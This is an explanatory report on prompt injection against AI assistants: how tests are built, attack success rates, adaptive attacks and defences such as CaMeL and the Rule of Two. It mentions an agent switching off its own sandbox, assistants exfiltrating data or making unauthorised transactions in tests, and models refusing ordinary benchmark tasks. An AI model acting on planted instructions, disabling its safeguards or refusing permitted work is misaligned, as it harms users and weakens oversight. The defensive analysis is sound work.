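### Attackers with their own agents

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a much larger theft. An attacker who seemed to be after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and written playbooks to scan for and collect thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents solved technical problems and changed network addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own systems.

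We can learn little about hijacked assistants from this case because the agents did what the attacker running them wanted. The attacker had broken into the cloud before starting the agents and did not have to trick a model with planted text. The stolen credentials belonged to third parties, who could have lost them even if they had never used AI. Disconnecting an assistant from its mail would not have protected them.

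The six hours are more useful as a measure of how quickly attackers can now work after a break-in, but Google told SiliconANGLE that it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against a real target.

Elastic Security Labs' *Threat Command* summarises an intrusion in which an AI attack system spent 16 days in four Amazon cloud accounts, using eight identities. The system once made 56 requests in 141 milliseconds, far faster than a person could. Six detection rules each caught only part of the activity.

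Of the three, attackers' use of their own agents has the strongest evidence, partly because AI companies can monitor how customers use their models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations in which attackers tried to use Claude, all of which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some attackers avoid this monitoring by running open-weight models, which anyone can download, in cloud accounts they have broken into.

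### Ordinary theft is already fast

Infostealers and phishing work whether or not the victim has an assistant. In 27 confirmed infostealer cases that Elastic examined, attackers logged in with stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection. The sample is small, and individual cases may have taken much longer. The most common entry point was a ClickFix page, used in 12 of the 27 cases.

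Elastic's phishing cases also took little technical skill. In one, the attacker persuaded a user to enter a code on Microsoft's genuine sign-in page, which approved a session the attacker had started. In others, attackers submitted stolen passwords through an older sign-in method that did not require a second step.

An intruder can also move quickly from one computer to the rest of a network. The security firm CrowdStrike measured an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups, according to VPN Central's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025*. These times measure different stages of an attack, so they cannot rank the methods, but they show how little time a defender has:

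| Attack | Stage measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious installer at a healthcare organisation | User follows the lure, malware starts | About 16 seconds |
| AMOS through Cursor | First download to upload of stolen data | Under 2 minutes |
| Elastic's 27 infostealer cases | Infection to login with stolen credentials | 8 minutes on average |
| CrowdStrike's criminal intrusions | First access to movement within the network | 29 minutes on average |
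| Google's multi-agent case | Harvest of thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours |

Ordinary theft also has many more documented victims. The security firm 7AI (2026) described a campaign that used fake Claude pages and a malicious code-editor extension, and reported more than 15,600 publicly documented victims. It had confirmed three incidents on systems it monitors. Straiker, another security firm, tracked a campaign that used 88 web domains to imitate AI developer tools and stole browser data, wallets and coding assistants' API keys.

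Campaigns like these exploit the popularity of AI tools, and so did the poisoned Claude Code extension that reached Cursor users in October. Victims think they are installing or fixing an assistant, but they install malware that doesn't depend on the assistant to work.

A fake repair guide also works for longer than a planted email like ShadowLeak's, because improving the model does not stop it.

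### Why are there so few confirmed hijackings?

One explanation is that criminals rarely try to hijack assistants, or rarely succeed. Google's search supports this, since it found mostly pranks and experiments. Many security firms are looking for a real case and have a commercial reason to publicise one, but the only candidates are one disputed file in a Downloads folder and some unproven payment scams. Simpler methods work well enough that criminals can wait until hijacking becomes easier.

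The other explanation is that hijackings happen and nobody recognises them. If a planted email makes the assistant forward a contract, the request looks like any other valid one, so the owner may blame a stolen password. Even if she finds the email, it may contain no malware for a scanner to detect.

Scanners can miss malicious files that run code, and a paragraph of ordinary English in an email gives them even less to detect. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file for Cursor that was designed to download and run a program when a developer opened a project. Security engines failed to detect it for several days after somebody submitted it to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners. An analyst later confirmed it was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it was already tracking.

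Poor reporting further limits the record of real attacks. Security Arsenal (2026), relaying a Dark Reading report, says an attacker used several infostealers to get into Claude accounts and that the number of victims is unknown. If nobody can count the victims of ordinary malware, any count of hijacked assistants is likely to be even less reliable.

The two explanations lead to very different totals. One known case would imply about two hijackings in total if investigators recognise half of them, but about 1,000 if they recognise one in 1,000. Nobody has measured the share they recognise, and one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

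A lack of reports is better evidence that a crime is rare when victims are likely to notice it and complain. Large-scale payment fraud through assistants would produce disputed charges and complaints, much as thieves' use of stolen Claude sessions led Anthropic to issue refunds in August. The lack of such complaints is therefore fair evidence that this fraud is still rare. But copying a few documents from one mailbox creates no disputed charge, and the owner may never have a reason to complain, so a lack of reports is very weak evidence that this kind of theft is rare.

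The assistants' providers are in the best position to find out, because they can compare what an assistant read with the tool calls it made next. OpenAI has compared real-world injections with social engineering, which implies that it has examined some. If providers published how many injections led to a harmful tool call and how many they blocked, that would do more to settle the question than another search of public web pages.

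## How often do the attacks work when tested?

Nobody can count the hijackings that go unnoticed, but researchers who plant the instructions themselves can check whether each one worked. Success rates in their tests range from 0% to more than 90%. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers set up the test, especially how freely the attacker could revise an attack and try again.

### How a test is built

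To test an assistant like the developer's, researchers might take these steps:

1. Build a mock mailbox and give the assistant an ordinary task, such as summarising the unread mail.
2. Plant instructions in one of the messages.
3. Choose the attacker's goal, such as getting a contract sent to an outside address.
4. Decide how many attempts the attacker gets.
5. Fix a rule for success, for example that the mock mail service has sent the contract to that address.

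The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal, and it depends on all of these choices. In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested malicious MCP tools and had a language model grade each attempt on a four-step scale. The lowest grade meant that the agent never called the attacker's tool, and the second-highest meant that it tried to do what the attacker wanted but failed. The researchers counted only the top grade as a success, which meant that the agent achieved the attacker's whole aim. Counting lower grades as well would have given a higher rate for the same runs.

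The number of attempts matters just as much. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the test report published with the model) also includes results for the earlier Opus 4.8. In one set of coding tests, 17.44% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, but the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 38 of them. The share of scenarios is the more relevant figure if an attacker can keep trying.

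Many tests also ensure that the assistant sees the planted text, although real attacks can fail before that point. Anthropic chose the environments for its browser test so that Claude always saw the text, whereas a real planted email may land in a spam folder or sit unread. The test's success rate therefore applies only to attacks that the assistant has read.

Zhang and colleagues counted an MCP tool as vulnerable if an outsider's text could reach the model through it. They chose not to use success rates, arguing that these vary too much with the wording of the attack and the choice of model. Their finding holds when a user changes models, but it doesn't show how often an attack would work.

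AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is an early full test of this kind. It has 97 user tasks in mock settings, including an office and a bank, and 629 security test cases that each pair a user task with an attack. It also records whether the agent finished the user's task, because an assistant that refused every request would be safe but useless. The best agents of the time completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against those agents in under 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate detector looked for injections. These results are for models that few people still use.

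### Why a fixed set of attacks makes a model look safe

When researchers reuse the same attacks for each new model, scores tend to improve until the test no longer distinguishes between strong models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company dropped two older injection tests, one of them covering connectors, because recent models had saturated them. Anthropic retired a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan for the same reason. A near-perfect score on such a test shows that a model resists the attacks in the test, but attackers can write new ones.

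In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using optimisation software and human testers, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

In an adaptive test, the attacker can revise the attack after seeing how the model responds. Li and colleagues ran one in 2026 with 95 everyday tasks and 527 tools, to which they added malicious tools. Their software refined the attack over repeated runs against one model, GLM-4.6, and reached an average success rate of 74.4% across three goals: stealing information, making unauthorised changes and derailing the agent's work. When they used the finished attacks on four other models without further tuning, the average fell to 24.5%.

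Some of that fall may be because the other four models were harder to attack, but it also fits the earlier finding that an attack works best against the target it was made for. The attacker in this test had already placed a malicious tool among those the agent could use, so neither figure applies to a stranger who can only send an email.

Anthropic argues that adaptive tests can overstate the danger because real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and risk detection with every attempt. In its own tests, the attacker can work directly on the test scenarios and try many times. The argument is fair for the developer's mailbox, since a stranger cannot see her files or her list of connectors. It is weaker for the assistant itself, because an attacker can subscribe to the same product, practise on their own account for a month, and send her only the version of the attack that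 worked.

### What the latest system cards report

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test included. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) makes the slightly stronger claim that it is more resistant than Opus 5. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions, so better injection results do not mean that the model is more cautious in general.

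The detailed results for Opus 5 give a rough baseline for the newer model. Anthropic tested coding and screen control with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. For the browser test, professional red-teamers (people hired to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it) wrote the attacks. The safeguards in the first two tests were probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test used auto mode, which adds a classifier that checks the model's tool calls.

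| Test | Model | Successful attempts, without safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 and 15 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 and 4 of 40 |
| Screen control, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 and 8 of 14 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 and 1 of 14 |
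| Browser, 10 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 and 1 of 129 |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 and 0 of 129 |

These figures are for the models with extended thinking, which lets them reason at length before acting. This did not reliably help, because it made Opus 4.8 harder to attack in the coding test but easier to attack in the browser.

The safeguards made a very large difference in the browser and a modest one in screen control. The table doesn't show whether the extra classifier explains the gap, because Anthropic did not report auto mode results for the other two tests.

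A model's resistance to attacks can also vary by setting. Without safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts and 29.7% of browser attempts. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of using the same model in a browser.

Another reason to be careful with the coding figures for Opus 5 is that Anthropic trained the attacker on earlier models, then used it on the new ones in the same scenarios. Li and colleagues' attacks lost about two-thirds of their success when used on other models, so an attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might well have a success rate above 0.56%.

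In OpenAI's own tests, 0.21% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would probably do worse against an unfamiliar attacker, because OpenAI ran these tests with an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used the same approach to train the model.

The outside test in OpenAI's card shows a smaller improvement, about threefold. On 1,810 attacks from a Gray Swan competition, with safeguards on, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The other test measures success per query rather than within 15 attempts, but the outside figure is the better guide to what a stranger might achieve.

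Anthropic tested models with a related Gray Swan set, built with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and other model developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, which did best among other companies' models.

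The rates for Opus 5 (2.0%) and Astra (8.5%) can't be compared directly, because Anthropic and OpenAI used different selections of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both, with a rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's selection was harder to resist. Opus 5's rate was about a tenth of Sol's in the same test, and Astra's was about a third. This suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant, particularly as Anthropic tested it without extra safeguards, but each company chose how to run the test it published. To settle the question, a laboratory with no model to sell would need to test both models on the same attacks.

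OpenAI also built a test around a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour. In Anthropic's test, single attempts against Sol succeeded far less often, at 3.1%.

Assistants can also leak data or make unauthorised transactions without an attacker. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, which combine ambiguous instructions with complicated permissions, Astra had a data exfiltration rate of 4.5% and an unauthorised transaction rate of 4.3%, even with its default instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation. These situations were harder than ordinary office work, so the results are not estimates of everyday rates. Still, developers worried about data leaks have to consider the assistant's own mistakes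 as well as malicious emails.

### What zero successes can establish

Anthropic commissioned a separate test of Opus 5 in Claude Code's auto mode. It covered 72 scenarios, each run ten times, and no attack succeeded.

The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 720 runs succeeded. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 0.4%. When each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and it is roughly 3/n.

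But the ten runs of a scenario have the same task and planted instructions. A model that recognises the attack on the first run will probably recognise it on the other nine, so the repeats add little information. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, n is 72 and the bound is about 4%.

The screen-control results for Opus 5 suggest that the cautious figure is closer to the truth. The 0.54% success rate is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. The other 13 scenarios had no successes in 2,600 attempts. Anthropic would have learned more from testing one new scenario than from another hundred attempts at one of those 13.

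In the browser test, auto mode blocked every attack on Opus 5. The same calculation puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.2% if all 1,290 attempts are independent, and 2.3% if only the 129 scenarios are.

All these bounds apply only to attacks like those in the sample. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts in a small, targeted test. Anthropic told him that the behaviour was as designed.

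Both results can be right. Suppose one attack in 1,000 is of a kind that works 80% of the time, and the rest never work. The average success rate is then 0.08%, and a test of 72 randomly chosen scenarios has about a 93% chance of missing that kind entirely. But an attacker who discovers it will use it every time.

The commissioned test is good evidence that auto mode stops the kinds of injection the test's designers thought to include, but poor evidence of how it would fare against a skilled person looking for a gap. Anthropic does not seem to regard Rehberger's result as a fault, so users have no reason to expect a patch.

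In an earlier Anthropic result, from February 2026, Opus 4.6 also resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Attacks on a later model, Opus 4.8, succeeded in 7.03% of attempts in the coding test above. A stronger attacker or harder scenarios seem a more likely explanation for the increase than a much weaker model.

### What repetition does to a small rate

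An attacker who fails once can usually send another email. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. To keep the attacker's overall chance below 1%, the developer would need an assistant that fell for no more than one attempt in 10,000.

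We can check the formula against published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single strong attack succeeded against an older model 4.7% of the time. The other rows come from Anthropic's 1,130 attacks.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Chance if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
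| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula gives too high a figure in every row, mainly because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose one assistant in ten has a weakness that lets 10% of attempts through, and the other nine are immune. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on an assistant picked at random. The real chance is about 10%, because the attacker almost always beats the weak assistant and never beats the others. For the last two models, rounding in the one-attempt rate also accounts for some of the overestimate.

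Variation of this kind can only lower the result, so the formula gives an upper limit for an attacker who repeats similar attempts. Detection lowers the result further, since a mail service may block the sender or the developer may notice something odd after the third message.

An attacker who learns between attempts can exceed that ceiling. Each failure shows what the assistant refuses, so the fiftieth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. The 4.7% for Opus 4.5, measured on first attempts, would then understate the success rate of later ones.

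Results also aren't independent when an attacker sends the same email to many people. Suppose 10,000 users have the same assistant and the average success rate is 0.1%, or ten victims. If the results were independent, the attacker could expect close to ten victims almost every time. But all the assistants run the same model, so one wording may fail for all 10,000 users and another may work on hundreds before the provider reacts.

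## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

If one planted email in a thousand gets past the model, what the developer loses depends on the defences between the model's tool call and her accounts. Some defences act on the text before the model responds to it. Others act on the tool call, the program that carries it out, the credential or the connector. Monitoring helps only after something has gone wrong. All of these defences also interfere with some useful work.

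### Model training and input classifiers

Model training and classifiers stop most familiar attacks without interrupting the user, but they do much worse against carefully prepared ones. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, compared their own design with about a dozen others. Without a defence, 21.2% of the AgentDojo attacks on the model Qwen3-max succeeded. A filter that used a language model to remove suspicious text cut this to 0.8%. On AgentLAB, where an automated attacker refines each attack in advance and spreads it over several records, the same filter only lowered the rate from 76.3% to 60.3%.

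A filter also has to let legitimate instructions through. Li and colleagues describe a website that emails the user a one-time code with instructions to enter it on a confirmation page. An assistant that ignored every instruction in an email couldn't finish signing in.

Training can make a model less useful. Two published methods lowered the attack success rate of the open model Llama 3.3 on AgentDojo from 15.5% to 3.4% and 1.5%, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 50.2% and 48.1%. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary tasks in a related benchmark when there was no attack. They suspect that the model associates this benchmark with prompt injection, so it may refuse far less often in everyday use.

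### Approval prompts

An approval prompt can stop a harmful tool call even after the model has followed a planted instruction, if the user reads the prompt and can tell what the action would do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to show the reviewer the proposed effect and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A user who would approve "send email" as routine is more likely to question "send the customer list to an address you have never used".

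The main weakness is approval fatigue. People get into the habit of saying yes when prompts are frequent and nearly always harmless. If the developer sees 40 prompts a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, she will see a harmful one about once every 250 working days, after approving thousands of others. Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that careful people also make mistakes when they are tired. The security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when he was jet-lagged.

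Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, suggest that the assistant ask users whether they trust the data instead of asking them to approve each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the assistant can ask the developer once whether she trusts the email, then do all ten. She has only one prompt to read carefully, but if she wrongly trusts the email, her one answer approves ten harmful actions.

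Approval prompts also limit unattended work. A task triggered by an email at 2 a.m. has to wait until the user wakes up or run without their approval.

### Sandboxes and outbound limits

A sandbox still works after an attacker has misled the model. If it blocks access to the folder that holds the user's SSH keys, the assistant's commands cannot read them. A list of approved domains also blocks requests to a site the attacker has just set up.

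Site allowlists and sandboxes both have gaps. In the Cowork case, the attacker received files through an account on an approved site. Claude Code's sandbox does not cover MCP servers, and Cursor's agent switched off its own sandbox. OpenAI warns that an agent with a command line and unrestricted outbound access can get around controls placed elsewhere. The operating system therefore has to enforce limits that the assistant cannot change.

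Strict limits block everyday programming tasks, such as downloading a new package, looking up an error message or testing against a live service. Each exception a programmer adds gives an attacker another possible route. Programmers who find the limits too annoying may turn them off or move to a tool that has none.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A credential with narrow permissions limits what a misled assistant can do and what a thief can do with a copy. OpenAI recommends that companies tie credentials to tasks. When a person starts a task, the system creates a token that records the person, the agent and the permitted purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular service and action. It keeps these credentials out of the model's context, so the model cannot reveal them.

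But checking a credential's permissions does not show whether an action is part of the agent's job. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent is allowed to pay this supplier and the price is below its limit, so renewing the subscription would pass every permission check, even though nobody had asked the agent to commit the firm to a contract.

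A planted email can exploit the same gap. Narrow credentials also prevent the assistant from doing some useful work, such as repairing the live booking system. If a key expires every hour, the developer may have to renew it during a long task.

### Connector vetting

Vetting can keep a dishonest or badly written connector away from the assistant. Zhang and colleagues built a program that looks for vulnerable tools using only their descriptions. It found 94 of the 95 vulnerable tools they had confirmed, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. That figure excludes false alarms, and finding a weakness does not always lead to a fix. Even a vetted tool that reads web pages will always bring strangers' text to the model, because that is its purpose.

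Reviewers may be unable to read a server's code. Of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry, 3,007 (16%) ran remotely and had neither a package nor a link to source code.

Reviews also go out of date. At the rate of change PromptArmor measured, about seven of every 20 connectors will change in six weeks. OpenAI advises companies to keep new actions switched off until somebody has reviewed them, and to test connectors both alone and together. For a small firm, this work could take more time than the connectors save.

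*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version of MCP with verified identities, mutual authentication, policy checks and audit logs. These measures could address the problem of servers that do not check who is calling them, but a verified mail server would still deliver a stranger's email to the model, including any malicious instructions in it.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) compares 12 defences for MCP against a list of 23 kinds of attack. No single defence covers more than 34% of the list. The paper's own design combines several defences and covers 91%, but only in theory.

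### Monitoring and fast revocation

Monitoring can catch an attack that got past every other defence and limit how long it lasts. OpenAI recommends recording who started a task, which agent ran it, what each tool call did, where it sent data and who approved it. These records would let the developer distinguish a harmful request that her settings blocked from one that went through.

Someone who finds an attack in progress has to both stop the task and revoke its credentials. Stopping the task may not invalidate a token that another service already holds, and revoking a token may not stop a job that is already running.

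Fast revocation would have limited the three-hour cloud takeover, but not the AMOS theft, which took less than two minutes. Revoking access also cannot remove an attacker's copy of a contract. A small firm may have nobody watching at night, and if software cuts off access automatically, a false alarm can stop real work. Detailed logs are also a risk because they may contain the private messages the firm wants to protect.

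### How CaMeL handles a mail task

All these defences leave one model to read the stranger's text and decide what to do next. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design that splits those two jobs. Suppose the developer asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Willison uses this example to explain the design:

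1. A language model called the planner reads her request and the tool descriptions, but not her mail. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends him the reminder.
2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the planner cannot read it.
3. A second language model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only an email address.
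4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it. Because the email may contain a stranger's text, the address also counts as untrusted.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule about recipients. If the developer already trusts this address, the reminder goes out. If she does not, the interpreter can ask her first.

The email might also contain instructions to forward a contract. The second model may try to follow them, but it has no tool for sending anything, and the program has no step that fetches a contract.

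The attacker can still make the second model return a false address. Willison's Dual LLM design (2023), on which CaMeL builds, also separated the planner from the reader, but it would have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL's tags make it possible to catch the false address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the rules as small functions that take the proposed tool call, its inputs and their tags, and return "allow" or "deny".

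*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses this protection mathematically as the property that changing untrusted data cannot alter any value the system treats as trusted. In its version of a mail task, planted text cannot change the subject or body, and the recipient's address stays marked as untrusted.

The split can also improve privacy. The planner's provider sees the developer's request but not her email, and the second model can be small enough to run on her laptop.

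### What CaMeL costs

Li and colleagues' ToolFence test gives these results for Qwen3-max:

| Defence | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 70.1% | 11.2% | 74.4% |
| Filter based on a language model | 63.2% | 0.8% | 60.3% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
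| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0.0% | 29.4% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in AgentDojo but failed about a third of the ordinary tasks that the undefended agent could complete. On a subset of tasks, it also took about 13 times as long.

In many of the lost tasks, the assistant has to read something before it knows what to do. The planner can write a program to extract an address from an email, but it cannot plan for "do the jobs listed in this email" without seeing the list. The planner also has to know the format of each tool's results in advance.

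The CaMeL defence reduced task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on professional tasks shared among several agents. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

In the security test, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so a fixed set of attacks cannot show how much protection CaMeL adds to the newest models. The argument for CaMeL is that it should also stop attacks nobody has written yet, because its planner never reads the planted text, however persuasive that text is.

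Attacks through poisoned tool descriptions still succeeded 12.3% of the time against CaMeL in the ToolFence test, probably because the planner has to read those descriptions to write its program. CaMeL's zero attack success rate on AgentDojo therefore does not hold for every kind of attack. Li and colleagues were testing a rival to their own design, though, so an independent repeat would be useful.

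### Designs that followed in 2026

ToolFence lets the model read results and choose its next step as usual, but checks each tool call against permissions it derives from the user's request. If the developer asks the assistant to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, ToolFence permits one payment of that amount, and only to the account number in that bill. If a planted email supplies a different account number, ordinary software blocks the call. If the job later needs another tool, a separate model reviews the request and can add a permission for it.

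When Li and colleagues removed the check on where each input came from, the attack success rate in another benchmark rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. ToolFence took 1.63 times as long to run as an undefended agent, compared with 13 times for CaMeL. However, ToolFence cannot verify that the bill is genuine. If a fraudster wrote the bill, the account number would still come from the right file and the payment would go through.

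CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read a database, another sent messages and the third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but someone had planted text in the database. The coordinator included the summary in its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as coming from the user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

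Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. On the paper's benchmark, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* adds static verification, which checks a program before it runs.

Screen control is harder to protect because the planner has to prepare for whatever might appear on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a program with about 40 branches, compared with about four for an AgentDojo task. This system kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance. Planted text could not add a step to the program, but a fake cookie notice could still trigger a branch written for real notices and lead the assistant to the attacker's site.

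Some products now have limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. An owner on a Claude Team plan can block the assistant from sending email, and ChatGPT's rule against changing web addresses stayed in force even when the model followed planted instructions. The results for CaMeL and these later designs come from benchmarks, so they do not show how well the designs would handle a year of real email.

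### The Rule of Two in a mailbox

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is simpler than CaMeL because it restricts what a whole session can do instead of tracking each piece of data. An unsupervised session may have at most two of three properties: untrusted input, access to private data and the ability to act.

For a mail assistant, this leaves three choices. It can read only messages from trusted senders and act on them freely. It can work with strangers' messages in a test environment that contains nothing private. Or it can read the whole inbox but send a message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. The third choice suits the developer best because she needs to read mail from new customers.

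A session can also change configuration partway through. In Meta's example, an agent researches something on the web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Planted text may still be in the agent's context, but it can no longer make the agent send data out. The text could still corrupt the results if the agent can edit those systems.

The rule is easy to explain and needs no new software, but somebody has to classify every tool correctly. Trusted senders can also lose control of their accounts. Meta accepts that some useful jobs do not fit the rule, such as background tasks that need all three properties when nobody is available to approve them.

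### Should assistants have layers or hard limits?

Vendors have good reason to combine imperfect defences. People buy desktop assistants to handle jobs that nobody planned for, and a hard limit blocks some of those jobs even when there is no attack. OpenAI says no single layer of control can determine that an action is safe, so it recommends several, each able to catch what another misses.

Many security researchers reply that an attacker will keep trying until something gets past all the layers. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. The paper's design patterns deliberately restrict agents so that they cannot solve arbitrary tasks. Bruce Schneier, in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025),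 welcomes CaMeL for treating the model as an untrusted component instead of relying on it to police itself.

Hard limits cause less approval fatigue than their reputation suggests. Software doesn't need to ask the user to approve an action if it can show that the action depends only on trusted data. Kolluri and colleagues found that tagging data could remove up to a third of approvals without reducing the number of completed tasks. But they compared it with an agent that asks before every consequential action. Claude's Auto mode asks much less often, so its users might see more prompts with tagging.

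Layered defences preserve more of an agent's functions than deterministic limits do, though the usual comparison exaggerates the difference. Deterministic limits have reduced task completion in AgentDojo by up to 30%. But as Kolluri and colleagues point out, those tests let the undefended agent take every action, while a cautious product would stop to ask a person about many of them. Their agent, Prudentia, completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES, an earlier design of the same type, so the gap is shrinking but still exists.

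Both approaches have the drawback of requiring administrative work. With CaMeL, somebody has to write and maintain rules for each tool, and Willison says he finds such policies hard to get right, despite two decades in application security. The layered programme that OpenAI describes also requires inventories, reviews, logs and trained responders. An individual can't do either properly, so that person's safety depends largely on the vendor's defaults.

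The choice between layered defences and hard limits depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Layers are enough for a meeting summary, because if a filter occasionally lets through an instruction that spoils it, the user can ask for another. Hard limits are worth the lost convenience for bank transfers, new administrator accounts and customer data leaving the firm. OpenAI's own guide likewise says that advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

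### Separating the developer's connections

The developer can apply the same reasoning without waiting for a new product. She puts the web, mail, the shared drive and the code host in four separate sessions. The trusted folder, the cloud console and the payment service share a fifth, which reads no outside content. With U for sources of untrusted text, P for private data and O for ways out, the count becomes:

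| Session | U | P | O | Possible paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mail | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared drive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code host | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trusted folder, cloud console, payments | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The number of data-theft paths falls from 96 to 3. An email can still make the assistant leak other email, but not the customer list in the payment service. The number of pairs of an untrusted source and a place where the assistant can make changes also falls, from 24 to 3. If she blocks the assistant from sending mail and sends its drafts herself, two data-theft paths remain.

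The assistant can no longer do any task that crosses these boundaries. It can't read a customer's complaint and issue the refund, or turn an emailed bug report into a code change. Even her original request to look up the hosting price and enter it in the cost sheet now takes two sessions, and she has to copy the figure from one to the other herself. If she pastes in the whole web page instead, the second session also receives the stranger's text.

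The sessions also must not share files or memory. If the mail session can run commands on her laptop, it may be able to read the trusted folder. If all five sessions share a memory, instructions planted in one can affect another. She should turn shared memory off and disconnect the other services before each session. If her product cannot limit connections this way, she needs separate accounts.

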